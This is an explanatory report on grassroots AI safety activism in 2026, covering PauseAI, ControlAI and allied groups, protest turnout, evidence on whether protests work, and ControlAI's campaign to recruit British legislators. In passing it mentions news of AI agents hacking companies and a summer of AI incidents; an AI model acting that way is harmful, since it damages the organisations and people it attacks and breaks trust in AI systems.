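# What grassroots AI safety activism has changed in policy and at AI companies

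## Who are the activists, what do they want, and what would count as success?

Grassroots AI safety activism is organised pressure by volunteers and ordinary citizens, often supported by a small paid staff, to slow, stop or restrict the development of advanced AI because of its dangers. It targets governments and frontier labs (companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable models). Most of these activists are worried about superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at nearly all mental work and that its makers might fail to control. They most often ask for a pause, which would halt the training of more capable general-purpose systems, usually under an international treaty.

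The movement is young and started small. *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) reported that two people attended the first protest by PauseAI's British chapter, outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023. By the end of 2026, London had seen several marches of a few hundred people, and American groups had staged rallies in dozens of cities on a single day. Activists also fasted, blocked office doors, and wrote to and briefed their representatives. How much they achieved depends partly on what they asked for, which differs between groups.

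### The groups and their demands

PauseAI is the best known of the activist groups. Joep Meindertsma started it on a Discord chat server in 2023, and it is now a federation of more than fifteen national groups, with Maxime Fournes as chief executive. It wants a treaty that would let an international AI safety agency decide when anyone may build more powerful systems, and let any sufficiently large group of countries veto the release of a superhuman one. PauseAI UK, which Joseph Miller directs, wants the same treaty and also campaigns for smaller steps towards it, such as a British law making developers liable for harm their AI does. PauseAI US also campaigns for a global pause, but it is a separate organisation with its own leadership and only informal ties to the other PauseAI groups.

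ControlAI relies much more on professionals. Its paid staff brief legislators, and it has a mailing list of over 200,000 supporters who can write to those same legislators. It wants to prohibit the development of superintelligence and set binding rules for the most powerful systems short of that.

StopAI, a small San Francisco Bay Area group known mostly for blockading lab offices, rejects a temporary halt and demands a permanent ban. Stop the AI Race, started by the filmmaker Michaël Trazzi, asks for much less. It wants labs to commit to a conditional pause, publicly promising to stop developing frontier models if every other major lab credibly does the same.

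Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, and Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion, set up Pull the Plug in Britain at the end of 2025, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*. The group calls for legally binding citizens' assemblies to decide how AI should develop. It campaigns mostly on present harms, and its *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* names misinformation, surveillance, copyright theft and data centres but doesn't mention extinction.

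The newest and broadest of these efforts is the "Freeze AI" coalition, which held a national walkout in the United States on 20 October 2026. Irreplaceable, a nonprofit that climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labour unions launched that August, is the organiser. The coalition wants development to stop so that the public and Congress can set limits, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026). Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists eighteen partners, including National Nurses United, the Sunrise Movement, Public Citizen and Stop the AI Race. The page includes human extinction among the risks of AI, alongside lost jobs, surveillance and damage to the climate, and presents the 1982 nuclear freeze rally as its model.

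These demands overlap enough for the groups to march together, but they imply different tests of success. If the head of one lab publicly promised a conditional pause, Stop the AI Race would have won part of what it asked for, while StopAI would have won close to nothing. For PauseAI, the promise would be a preliminary step. Before the London march of February 2026, PauseAI UK's *PauseAI x Pull the Plug* asked every AI company's chief executive to state publicly that they would pause if all the others stopped too and independent auditors monitored companies and countries. Pull the Plug could succeed completely by its own standard even if a binding assembly met, heard the evidence and voted to continue building AI.

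PauseAI's leaders describe the pause as a means of preventing catastrophe, and say they would support a better method if one emerged. That seems sensible, but it further complicates defining success, because even a signed treaty would be only a means to their goal.

### Where grassroots activism ends

The definition excludes protest by lab employees and lobbying by think tanks. Employees who sign an open letter or resign in protest have influence because of what they know and because their employer needs them. Think tanks that lobby ministers have influence because of their expertise and access. Grassroots groups mostly lack these advantages and rely instead on the number of people who will turn up, write letters and remember the issue at an election. Counting all three as grassroots activism would credit volunteers with changes that insiders or professional lobbyists brought about.

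Grassroots activism and policy work overlap, however, and ControlAI does both. PauseAI's leaders class it as a policy organisation, alongside the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which drafts treaty texts. It also counts as grassroots because it has a mailing list and because its constituents' letters reach the same offices as its staff's briefings. PauseAI's volunteers do policy work too. Its German chapter has briefed more than 40 members of the Bundestag, and PauseAI UK has drafted speeches for members of Parliament. Union and civil rights leaders backed Irreplaceable from the start, so it is hard to call it a grassroots movement, even if the people who walked out were ordinary citizens.

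Lab insiders' public statements also bring the grassroots groups supporters and campaign material. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and was resigning from Anthropic, accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Foot reported that tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI UK's campaign within days, after that warning and a run of news about AI agents hacking companies. Irreplaceable then quoted Coxon on its walkout page, alongside serving lab employees and the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI. A campaign's membership can therefore jump because of something that happened inside a lab.

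### Outputs, outcomes and impact

The claims that activists make for their work can concern outputs, outcomes or impact. An output is what the activists do, such as holding a march or a briefing. An outcome is what others then do, such as voting or changing a company's rules. Impact is the resulting change in the world, such as less risk or slower development.

PauseAI UK's work on a British cyber security bill has produced outputs and a modest outcome. The outputs are the amendments the group drafted and the evidence it sent to the parliamentary committee. The outcome is that the MP Iqbal Mohamed tabled one of the amendments, though tabling an amendment does not make it law. One of the group's proposals would have created a way to tell the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, about cyberattacks that use AI in new ways. Impact would be an attack stopped,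 or contained sooner, because of such a report. Getting from outputs to outcomes, and from outcomes to impact, depends on other people acting, so a group can succeed at one stage and fail at the next.

The groups mostly report their outputs. In a mid-2026 summary of its recent work for donors, PauseAI counted about 80 organisers from fifteen countries at a conference in Brussels, emails to representatives in fourteen countries, an estimated 1,000 more emails from a French campaign, and around 200 volunteer applications a month. A few items go a step beyond outputs. Eight members of the European Parliament came to PauseAI's event in Brussels, and 152 German professors signed a statement that the German chapter had written. The signatures count as more than an output, even though the group collected them, because the professors chose to sign.

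There are ordinary reasons for this, since a group controls its outputs, produces them quickly and can count them easily. PauseAI was a partial exception, because it could not track how many people took part in its email campaigns until it adopted a new tool in 2026. The size of each output still matters. PauseAI UK told potential donors that a documentary screening it held in Parliament had helped to inform MPs and peers about AI legislation. When Trazzi, whose film it was, asked how many had come, Miller said two MPs, one member of the House of Lords and four or five staff.

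PauseAI has an argument for being judged by outputs such as trained organisers and working chapters. It says a pause needs a visible public mandate, agreement among elites, political will in several major governments, a worked-out technical framework, and an organisation that can turn a sudden crisis into political action. It thinks it can supply the public mandate, the political will and the organisation, and that the organisation has to exist before the crisis. If so, organisers and chapters are worth having long before any law changes. But until a crisis came, a group building useful capacity would send donors much the same report as a group that was merely busy.

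PauseAI's budget is small. The organisation says it has spent under $600,000 in total since 2023, excluding PauseAI US. The British chapter costs about £100,000 a year. In mid-2026 the global organisation said that its money would run out in October, that it needed $300,000 a year to keep running, and that about $1 million a year would let it grow as planned. These figures understate the cost of the work because most of the labour is unpaid. Fournes, for example, worked full-time for two years without a salary. But even if the true cost were several times higher, it would be unreasonable to expect effects on the scale of a well-funded lobby.

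### How many people turn up

Turnout is the simplest output to compare, and it matters to the groups' own theory of how to influence politicians. PauseAI's leaders draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that movements impress politicians by showing worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. Turnout figures are less reliable than they appear in headlines.

The London march of 28 February 2026 is the best documented. In a press release that day, PauseAI (2026) put the crowd at more than 300 and called it the largest protest ever to focus specifically on AI. Transformer also estimated a peak of 300, and reported Pull the Plug's figure of 500 for the whole day, including the discussion afterwards. Both figures could be right, since one is a peak and the other a running total. However, in Extinction Rebellion UK's *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES* (2026), a volunteer described marching with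 "thousands of other people", far more than any other count. Miller has since called the 300 "highly uncertain", because the crowd was too big for anyone to see all of it at once.

The usual crowd figures for San Francisco are about 200 in March and about 400 in July, but it is unclear who did the counting. The writer Robin Sloan, who joined the July march, put the crowd in the "low hundreds", which fits 400 only loosely. There is no national total for the October walkout. KQED reported rallies across 50 cities and college campuses but saw only about two dozen people outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco, so the number of sites is a poor guide to turnout.

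Reports differ widely on the size of PauseAI's London march on 21 November. Haberler's *Londra'da yüzlerce eylemci yapay zeka düzenlemesi için Downing Sokağı'na yürüdü* (2026), a Turkish news report, said hundreds walked from the BBC to Downing Street. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) put the number at around 1,000 without saying who counted, and also reported that PauseAI had described the rally as its largest so far. The higher figure may well have come from the organisers, so it is safer to treat it as an upper bound.

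| Event (2026) | Reported turnout | Who counted |
|---|---|---|
| London, 28 February | About 300 at peak; 500 over the day | 300: PauseAI, with the same estimate in Transformer; 500: Pull the Plug |
| San Francisco, March | About 200 | Unclear |
| San Francisco, July | About 400; "low hundreds" | 400: unclear; "low hundreds": Sloan, a participant |
| US walkout, 20 October | No national total; about two dozen in San Francisco | KQED, for San Francisco only |
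| London, 21 November | Hundreds to about 1,000 | Hundreds: Haberler; 1,000: Mills, no counter named |
| London, 5 December (Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug) | Hundreds | Mills, no counter named |

The groups also drew people with different concerns, and not everyone in these totals was marching to prevent a superintelligence. At the February march, Transformer found illustrators angry about stolen work and many people worried about data centres and water. Some placards at the San Francisco walkout were also about water.

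### Do the protests double every seven months?

In the first half of 2026, while asking for funds, PauseAI UK said that attendance at its protests had been doubling roughly every seven months. It built one of its two pictures of success on that trend. Protests keep doubling, an AI disaster short of extinction frightens the public, a million people march on Westminster, and the prime minister agrees to open negotiations for a global pause. (In the other picture, 10,000 dedicated volunteers lobby every MP. Miller put the current numbers at about 20 people who help behind the scenes for more than three hours a month, and perhaps 100 who reliably turn out.)

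Trazzi, who supports the group and wanted it to get its funding, disputed the claim. Starting from 300 people in early 2026, a seven-month doubling time gives about 600 by October and only about 10,000 by February 2029, a hundredth of the million in the scenario. The rest would have to join because of the disaster. Trazzi then multiplied rough odds for the three things the scenario needs: 50% that the doubling continues, 10% that a suitable disaster occurs, and 10% that the government responds as hoped. The product is 0.5%. The February 2025 protest had also been smaller than the trend implied, and the February 2026 march was a joint event, so crediting all 300 marchers to PauseAI inflated the last point on the curve.

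Miller accepted most of this, calling the comments on the trend "basically valid" and saying that nobody should take the seven months seriously as a specific number. The point was only that protests were growing at an increasing rate. Miller disputed the 0.5%, reasonably arguing that a government is far more likely to act after a disaster, so the last two odds should not be multiplied as if they were independent. Miller also thought 150 was a little low for PauseAI's share of the February crowd.

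Miller attributed the weak turnout of February 2025 to having been busy and putting far less work into that protest. He said attendance always tracks the effort spent on organising. If he is right, attendance reflects organisers' hours at least as much as public alarm, and a chapter that hires staff will draw larger crowds whether or not anyone has changed their mind.

The November march is weak evidence for the seven-month doubling time. Doubling at that rate from 300 people gives a little over 700 by 21 November, which is within the range of reported attendance, but much slower growth would also fit that range. Between the two counts, in September, a resignation and a series of hacking stories also brought in tens of thousands of sign-ups within days. Even the highest estimate of the November crowd is a small fraction of those sign-ups.

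## How can anyone tell whether a protest or campaign caused a change?

Suppose British MPs spoke about AI risk more often in December 2026 than they had in August. PauseAI's London march in November could explain the increase, but so could a lab researcher's resignation and a run of hacking stories, which also reached MPs between those dates. MPs might have become just as worried if nobody had marched.

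Nobody can observe the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the activism. Attribution, or showing how much of a change is due to one cause rather than others, therefore always depends on an estimate. The estimate is especially hard to make for AI because there are so many confounders, which are things that drive both the activism and the change. Faster AI progress, AI incidents and press coverage all draw people to protests and worry politicians, so turnout and political concern would rise together even if protests had no effect. Political interest can also lead to activism, because organisers focus on legislatures that already show some interest.

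Controlling for confounders would help, but press coverage is both a confounder and one of the main ways a protest could work. Comparing only periods with equal coverage excludes whatever the protest achieved by getting into the newspapers, but analysts who ignore coverage credit the protest with the effects of other news.

### Simple comparisons and survey experiments

The simplest method is to measure something before and after a protest. Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026) cites polls taken before and after a wave of Just Stop Oil protests in Britain in 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group, rose from 50.4% to 53.7%. The Fund, which pays for disruptive climate activism, presents this as 2.02 million additional supporters. That number implies a population of about 61 million, several million more than the number of adults in Britain.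 More importantly, the two percentages alone don't show whether the protests or something else that happened in those weeks caused the rise. A before-and-after comparison is most convincing when the outcome had been flat for a long time and little else happened around the time of the protest, and AI has had few weeks that quiet lately.

Analysts can also compare a campaign with similar ones, or a place that had a campaign with a place that didn't. European governments stopped approving new genetically modified crops in the late 1990s, after a loud campaign against them, while American farmers went on to plant tens of millions of hectares. The campaign may well have mattered, but Europe had also just been through mad cow disease, and Green parties sat in several of its governments, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference the campaign caused. Selection can also skew comparisons,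 because activists choose their targets and people who look for precedents tend to remember the movements that won. Comparison is more useful for finding a base rate, meaning how often legislatures or companies make the same kind of change when nobody is campaigning for it.

In survey experiments, researchers avoid confounding by randomly assigning people to read either about a protest or about something else. They then ask both groups what they think. *Do protests work?*, Michael Dickens's critical review of the evidence, describes a 2021 meta-analysis of 16 studies, nearly all of them experiments. People who read news articles about nonviolent protests became more likely to express support for the protesters' cause. The average effect was 0.39 standard deviations in published studies and 0.22 in unpublished ones. This could mean that journals favour strong results, although the gap disappeared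 once the researchers accounted for the kind of protest. Researchers have used the same design to test whether radical groups help moderate ones. These experiments measure only the effect on people who read about a protest, but most people never hear about a march of 300, and those who do may have forgotten it by the next day. A survey of the public also can't show what moves a minister or a chief executive.

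### Rain and the Tea Party

In a natural experiment on protests, something outside anyone's control affects which places get a large one. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) used rainfall to study the first big coordinated rallies of the conservative Tea Party movement, held on 15 April 2009, the day American tax returns are due. An estimated 440,000 to 810,000 people attended in 542 counties. The organisers had fixed the date in advance, and fewer people came where it rained. Rain on a particular day should be unrelated to a county's politics once the analyst allows for how often it rains there in April.

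The researchers compared 588 counties that had at least a tenth of an inch of rain that day with 2,170 that had less. Rain cut the share of the population at a rally by 0.082 percentage points, about half the average turnout. In the 2010 elections to the House of Representatives, the share of the population voting Republican was 1.04 percentage points lower in the rainy counties. Dividing the second effect by the first gives between 12 and 13 extra Republican votes for each extra protester.

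A year and a half later, about 12% of survey respondents strongly supported the Tea Party, and the figure was nearly 6 points higher in dry districts than in rainy ones. Of the 24 votes in 2010 that a conservative lobby group scored, members of Congress from dry districts cast about one more conservative vote than members from rainy districts. Dry weather in 2009 also increased the number of local organisers in a county by 13% and roughly doubled attendance at the following year's rallies.

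Madestam and colleagues checked the design in two main ways. First, rain on the day of the rallies did not predict how counties had voted in 2008, before the movement existed. Second, they repeated the analysis using rain on hundreds of other April days from 1980 to 2008, and no date produced a cumulative effect as large. These checks make it hard to explain the result as a coincidence of geography.

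The votes-per-protester figure is less certain than the finding that the rallies mattered, because it assumes that rain affected politics only by keeping people at home. Rain may also have made the rallies duller for those who came, and local newspapers in places where it had rained ran about 20–25% less Tea Party coverage that week. Some of the effect could therefore come from enthusiasm or publicity rather than turnout.

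There is also some doubt about how the rallies produced the extra votes. Democratic votes did not fall, which Dickens reads as a sign that the rallies got sympathisers to the polls without converting anyone. The researchers think the rallies changed people's views, and their survey results support this. The rallies could have both raised turnout and changed views.

### The protests of the 1960s

In *Agenda Seeding*, Wasow (2020) studied black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. The paper's evidence that peaceful protest works differs in quality from its evidence that violent protest backfires, though people often cite it as proof of both.

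Wasow compared counties within 100 miles of a peaceful protest in the two years before a presidential election with similar counties that had none nearby. In counties that were at least 90% white, being near a peaceful protest was associated with a Democratic vote share about 1.6 percentage points higher. The analysis removes fixed differences between counties and matches them on factors such as population and the share of black residents. But it can't remove unmeasured differences, so the same pattern would appear if activists marched where white opinion was already softening.

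The rainfall test covers only violent protests, the 137 that followed the assassination of Martin Luther King Jr. on 4 April 1968. About 95% of them took place within a week. Wasow used rain in that week to predict where violence broke out, and estimated that the violence cut the Democratic vote share in overwhelmingly white counties by 5.6 to 7.9 points that November. Rain earlier or later in April had no detectable relationship with the vote, as one would expect if the violence was the cause.

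With ordinary regression and matching, the estimated damage from the same protests was only 1.6 to 1.8 points. Every method showed that the violence hurt the Democrats, but the estimates differed three- to fivefold depending on the method. When Wasow simulated the 1968 election without the violence, using a figure near the low end (1.96 points), the Democrat Hubert Humphrey won about 75% of the simulations. Even with a thousand or more counties and a good instrument, the direction of such an effect is much easier to establish than its size.

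### What Dickens concluded

Dickens looked only for natural experiments on real protests, excluding laboratory experiments and ordinary correlations. Dickens found five, which covered the Tea Party, the violence of 1968, the first Earth Day in 1970, the Women's March of 2017 and the Black Lives Matter protests of 2020.

Dickens dropped the Black Lives Matter study from his pooled estimates because it failed a placebo test. Rain in periods without major protests should not have predicted the 2020 vote, but it did in six of nine such periods. The study suggested that this happened because wet spells persist, so rain in April predicts rain in June. Dickens thought this explanation possible but was not confident enough to rely on it. The Women's March study had a different weakness. Rain did not predict attendance, so the study used a more complicated measure of bad weather.

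Only the Tea Party and Women's March studies reported results that Dickens could combine into an effect per protester. His pooled estimate is 11.95, with a standard error of 4.00, meaning that if an extra 1% of the population protests, the vote share of the side they favour rises by about 12 percentage points. To test how unpublished studies that found no effect might change this, he added an imaginary one for each real study. The estimate fell to 6.43 with almost the same standard error, and was no longer statistically significant. He meant the test to be harsh, but it is still a concern that a result from two studies depends so much on whether two others went unpublished.

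Dickens is 90% confident that protests work "in certain contexts", but says it is unclear how far the results generalise. In a later comment, he said he was perhaps 75% confident in the pooled result alone, and that weaker kinds of evidence brought him to 90%. He had donated to PauseAI US in 2024 and says he would prefer to find that protests work. The review has at least one error, dating the election in the Tea Party study to 2012 when the study used 2010, but Dickens describes his method in enough detail for readers to dispute particular steps.

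Dickens also broadly endorsed an earlier, more favourable review by Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest. A critic objected in *Protest movements* that the group had judged the strength of evidence by counting supportive studies. Out of 1,000 studies of something that has no effect, about 50 would find a significant effect by chance. Dickens avoids the worst of this problem because he considers how studies were designed, not just how many found an effect.

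However, economists who followed several American protest movements through Twitter, Google searches and frequent surveys found a lot of online activity but almost no effect on opinions or votes, except from the wave of protests after George Floyd's death. Given that result, 90% confidence seems defensible for the claim that some large protests have worked, but much too high for the claim that a typical one does.

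Holly Elmore of PauseAI US replied to Dickens that studies like these should only slightly adjust an organiser's judgement, because they define a protest's aims too narrowly and miss what it does for the movement itself. She has a point about movement-building, but the Tea Party study measured it and found some of its largest effects there. Organisers therefore have more reason to take this research seriously than her reply suggests.

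### How far the results carry over to AI

The protests in these studies were much larger than AI protests have been. The average Tea Party rally drew 815 people, and hundreds were held on one day. London's AI march of November 2026 drew at most about 1,000 people, roughly 0.01% of the city's population. Taken at face value, Dickens's pooled estimate implies that a march of that size would shift London's vote by about a tenth of a percentage point. That is too small for a poll to detect, and there is no good reason to think the relationship holds for such small crowds.

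It is also unclear which votes AI safety protests would shift. Tea Party supporters could vote Republican 19 months after their rallies, and the Women's March study counted votes for female candidates. Voters who want a pause in AI development mostly have no party to vote for on that issue. Many of the people the activists target, including company executives and the diplomats who prepare summits, are not elected.

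Dickens adds that nationwide protests can't have had aims far outside the Overton window, the range of policies that a mainstream politician can support without being dismissed. Americans in 2009 already had opinions about taxes, whereas many people who pass an AI march are hearing of an international treaty against superintelligence for the first time. The rainfall studies can't show whether that makes a protest more effective, because there is more room to inform people, or less effective, because the demand sounds strange.

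The political scientist Ryan Enos, whom Daniela Blei interviewed about Wasow's findings, urged caution in applying them even to recent protests over race, because racial politics had changed and the riots of the 1960s were far more destructive. Applying them to AI activism is riskier, because it differs even more from the protests Wasow studied.

The October AI walkout in the United States was roughly suited to a rainfall study, with many rallies on a fixed date two weeks before the midterm elections. But if the other rallies were as small as San Francisco's, rain could hardly have changed attendance enough to show up in election results.

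### Tracing a single decision

Most claims about AI activism concern a single vote, speech or company policy, so there is no large sample to analyse. Process tracing therefore suits these cases better than statistical analysis. The investigator lists the rival explanations, works out what traces each would have left, and looks for them. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) sets out four tests and illustrates them with "Silver Blaze", a Sherlock Holmes story about the death of a racehorse trainer.

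A claim has to pass a hoop test to survive, but passing doesn't prove it. In the story, Simpson carried a possible murder weapon, which keeps him on the list of suspects but would also keep anyone else who carried one. Similarly, if activists claim that their letter changed a company's policy, the letter should have arrived before the company decided. Minutes showing that managers had made the decision a month before the letter arrived would disprove the claim, unless they already knew it was coming.

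By contrast, passing a smoking-gun test strongly supports a claim, but failing one only slightly weakens it. In the story, someone drugs a stable boy's curried mutton. The maid had carried the dish from Straker's house, so the plan must have started there. The equivalent for a campaign would be an internal email in which an executive tells colleagues to change the policy because of the letter. Few investigators will see such an email, so not finding one is only weak evidence that the letter had no effect.

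Collier's weakest test is the straw in the wind, which makes an explanation only slightly more or less likely. A company employee's friendly remark about protesters would be this kind of evidence. The strongest is the doubly decisive test, which confirms one explanation and eliminates all the others. In social science, a single piece of evidence rarely does both, though several pieces together may.

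The strength of a piece of evidence depends on background knowledge. Suppose a company announces a new policy two days after a protest. Someone who thinks companies respond quickly to embarrassment would see the timing as strong evidence that the protest caused the change, while someone who knows that the policy must have taken months to negotiate would see it as evidence against that explanation.

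In *Process tracing and Bayesian updating for impact evaluation*, Befani and Stedman-Bryce combine these tests with explicit probabilities and apply the method to a campaign for universal health care in Ghana. The method reduces confirmation bias because evaluators have to consider how likely the evidence would be if the campaign had made no difference.

### A worked example

Suppose activists write to an AI company asking it to let outside safety researchers test its models before release. Three months later, the company grants access. Did the letter influence that decision?

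Suppose an investigator starts with a 20% probability that the letter carried real weight with the company. If it did, the chance of the company granting access was 90%. If it didn't, the chance was still 60%, because regulators, customers and the company's own staff wanted the same thing. Bayes' rule compares the two routes to the outcome:

- The letter mattered and the company granted access: 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.18
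- The letter did not matter and the company granted access anyway: 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.48

The probability that the letter mattered is 0.18 divided by the total of 0.66, or about 27%. The company did exactly what the activists had asked for, but this raises the investigator's estimate by only seven percentage points because the company was likely to grant access anyway. The same caution applies to real events. For example, company leaders called for a slowdown in September 2026 after years of protest, but also after a summer of AI incidents.

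Further evidence could change the figure a lot. Each row after the first starts from 27% and adjusts it for one discovery, again using invented probabilities.

| What the investigator learns | Chance of this if the letter mattered | Chance of this if it did not | Probability that the letter mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company granted access after the letter | 90% | 60% | 27% |
| Records show no decision before the letter (hoop test passed) | Nearly 100% | 70% | 35% |
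| Records show the company had already decided (hoop test failed) | Nearly 0% | 30% | Nearly 0% |
| An internal email gives the letter as the reason (smoking gun found) | 30% | 2% | 85% |
| A search finds no such email (no smoking gun) | 70% | 98% | 21% |

The most important number is the 60% chance of access without the letter's influence. If the company had refused such requests for years and no one else was pressing it, that chance might have been 10%, and the sequence alone would raise the probability that the letter made a difference to 69%. Comparing similar companies helps estimate the chance of access without a letter. If three out of five labs that received no letter granted the same access, 60% is a sensible guess, although labs copy one another and the five may not be independent.

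Even the 27% somewhat overstates the activists' influence. It is the probability that the letter carried weight, and a letter can carry weight with a company that would have acted anyway. If the chance of access without any letter was 60% in every case, the letter added at most 30 percentage points where it carried weight. The probability that it changed the decision is then 0.20 × 0.30 divided by 0.66, or about 9%. Campaigners usually report that a letter carried weight, but a donor who wants to know what their money bought should care more about whether it changed the decision.

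### Whose account to believe

Groups that need money have a reason to overstate their influence. Donors want results, and a group that says it probably made a small difference competes with others that say they changed the law. PauseAI UK's seven-month doubling claim, for example, appeared in an appeal for funds. Groups can also overstate their influence without being dishonest, because organisers see their own meetings and emails in detail and little of anyone else's, so they tend to emphasise their own work when explaining a success. When several groups lobby for the same thing, each can sincerely claim most of the credit.

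Insiders often have the opposite incentive, to play down activists' influence. An executive who admits that a blockade changed company policy invites another blockade. Politicians like to present their positions as their own judgement, and civil servants may not want to seem open to pressure. Insiders may also not know what influenced them, particularly if a protest merely got a colleague talking about the subject. So a company's denial that activists had any effect is weak evidence, since the company would probably deny it either way.

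Insiders can also overstate a campaign's influence. An MP who thanks campaigners for their letters is being polite to voters, and a lab employee who already agrees with the protesters may exaggerate their effect. A statement is stronger evidence when it goes against the speaker's interests, and stronger still when the speaker wrote it down at the time for colleagues rather than for the public. Such internal records are easier to get from governments than from companies, because British government departments have to answer freedom of information requests, subject to exemptions, and private AI labs do not.

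## Have activists changed what legislators do in Britain, Canada and the EU?

Parliaments publish their speeches, amendments and votes, so claims about legislators are easier to check than claims about companies. In Britain, activists have persuaded well over a hundred politicians to sign a warning about superintelligence, and a few of them have since proposed laws. By late October 2026 none of the proposals had passed, and the government had rejected the two most ambitious. In Canada and the EU, activists have so far got hearings and a conference.

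### How ControlAI recruits legislators

ControlAI's staff write to legislators they have never met to ask for a meeting. There they explain why some scientists think superintelligence could cause human extinction, and ask the legislator to sign a statement. They then ask signatories to speak publicly, and finally to act in Parliament by asking questions, joining debates or tabling amendments.

In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez describes holding more than 150 such meetings between September 2024 and February 2026. Of the 140 first briefings, 126 were with politicians themselves, not just their staff. The first ten or so supporters of the statement were the hardest to get. MPs and staffers who saw the draft said nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". After 40 or 50 people had signed, supporters began introducing their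 colleagues.

The statement had 125 signatories by 5 May 2026, according to an evaluation of the campaign by lgonza and a co-author. Ninety-three sat at Westminster, split almost evenly between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. About three staff members gathered the signatures, in just over 160 meetings. Of the politicians who did not already support the campaign when they met ControlAI, 48.5% signed.

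That is a high rate, but it applies only to politicians who agreed to a meeting, and they were presumably more open to the subject than those who ignored the email. The meetings also can't account for all 125 signatures. Even if all 160 meetings had been with politicians who had not yet signed, a 48.5% rate would give about 78 signatories. Something other than a meeting, such as a colleague's recommendation, therefore probably led more than a third of the 125 to sign.

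The campaign has gained signatures more slowly since around December 2025, although García Martínez says the message is spreading "faster and faster". It added seven or eight supporters a month before passing 100 around that time, then about five a month until it reached 125 in May. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) still put the total at "more than 125" at the end of July. ControlAI may have run out of easy recruits, or it may have moved its effort from collecting signatures to seeking legislation.

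Signing also commits a politician to less than the campaign's aims might suggest. Signatories agree that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and ask the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI. They don't ask for a pause or a ban, so politicians who want Britain to build more AI can sign alongside those who want to halt its development. Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP who now sits in the Lords and leads the campaign there, told Ahmed that success for her would include serious investment in Britain's own AI capabilities.

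### Staff briefings and constituents' emails

ControlAI's British subscribers have sent their representatives over 10,000 emails. lgonza and the co-author credit these emails alone with 5 to 10 signatories, which is one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails and 4–8% of all signatories. The movement's largest parliamentary result so far has come mainly from professional lobbying and only in small part from grassroots pressure.

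The estimate probably understates the emails' effect somewhat. García Martínez says that constituents' messages made the issue more salient to MPs and easier for them to engage with, and a politician who agreed to a briefing after a dozen emails would count as a success for the briefing. But most of the emails came in the second half of 2025, after the campaign's slow early stage, so they can't explain how it got started.

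Emails also look less wasteful when measured in hours. If each email takes three minutes, gaining one signatory takes 50 to 100 hours of volunteers' time. Three full-time staff work roughly 7,000 hours in sixteen months, or about 60 hours for each of the other signatories. These very rough figures suggest that the two methods take similar effort, and volunteers don't need salaries.

### Is 125 signatories a lot?

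lgonza and the co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and concluded that it was among the fastest and most efficient in recent political history. They have a conflict of interest, which they disclose. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped to found. ControlAI supplied much of the data and had the chance to comment on the draft. The evaluation ends by recommending that donors give ControlAI more money.

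A more basic problem with the comparison is that the campaigns signed up different groups of people. The Palestine Solidarity Campaign signed up local councillors, Greenpeace signed up voters, and ControlAI's total includes members of devolved legislatures. The table uses the evaluation's figures but adds a rate for MPs alone, the fairest common measure.

| Campaign and start date | Who signed up | Time taken | MPs per month |
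|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI, 2024 | 125 legislators, of whom about 46 were MPs | 16 months | About 3 |
| Zero Hour (climate and nature bill), 2020 | 192 MPs and 54 peers | About 5.5 years | About 3 |
| People's Pledge (referendum on EU membership), 2011 | 87 MPs | About 12 months | About 7 |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask (climate law), 2005 | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | About 10 |
| Conservative Environment Network, 2010 | Over 130 MPs at its peak | 15 years | Under 1 |
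| Net Zero Scrutiny Group, 2022 | About 50 signatories | About 3 years | About 1 |
| Results UK (anti-poverty charity), 1986 | Over 375 parliamentarians | 40 years | Under 1 |
| Palestine Solidarity Campaign pledge, 2025 | 1,152 councillors | About 2 months | None |
| Greenpeace's Climate Vote, 2023 | 223,737 voters | About 12 months | None |

By this measure, ControlAI recruited MPs at about the same pace as Zero Hour, which had only one or two people working on Parliament, and at less than half the pace of the People's Pledge. The sixteen-month count slightly overstates ControlAI's pace because it starts in December 2024. García Martínez dates the first briefings to September 2024, which would make it about twenty months. Campaigns also tend to sign up their most willing supporters first, so a new campaign's early pace will usually compare well with another's average over 15 or 40 years.

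An average result in this evaluation is still impressive for ControlAI, because it covered well-known and fairly successful campaigns, most of which started with advantages that ControlAI lacked. The People's Pledge had a wealthy Labour donor as its chair, and polls already showed 61% support for a referendum. Zero Hour began after Parliament had declared a climate emergency. When ControlAI started, only one sitting legislator in the world had signed a statement on extinction risk from AI. But novelty can also help a campaign, because few MPs had a party line on superintelligence to defy.

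The Big Ask is the most useful comparison because it ended in a law. Around 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, and Friends of the Earth built a coalition of more than 100 organisations. In Parliament, 412 MPs, 64% of the House, signed an early day motion, a parliamentary petition that requires very little of them. The government announced a climate bill 18 months after the campaign's launch, and the Climate Change Act became law in November 2008. ControlAI has about 46 MPs as signatories, about 7% of the House. They have arguably taken a bolder position than the climate MPs did, but ministers can ignore 7% of MPs much more easily than 64%.

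### Who meets the ministers

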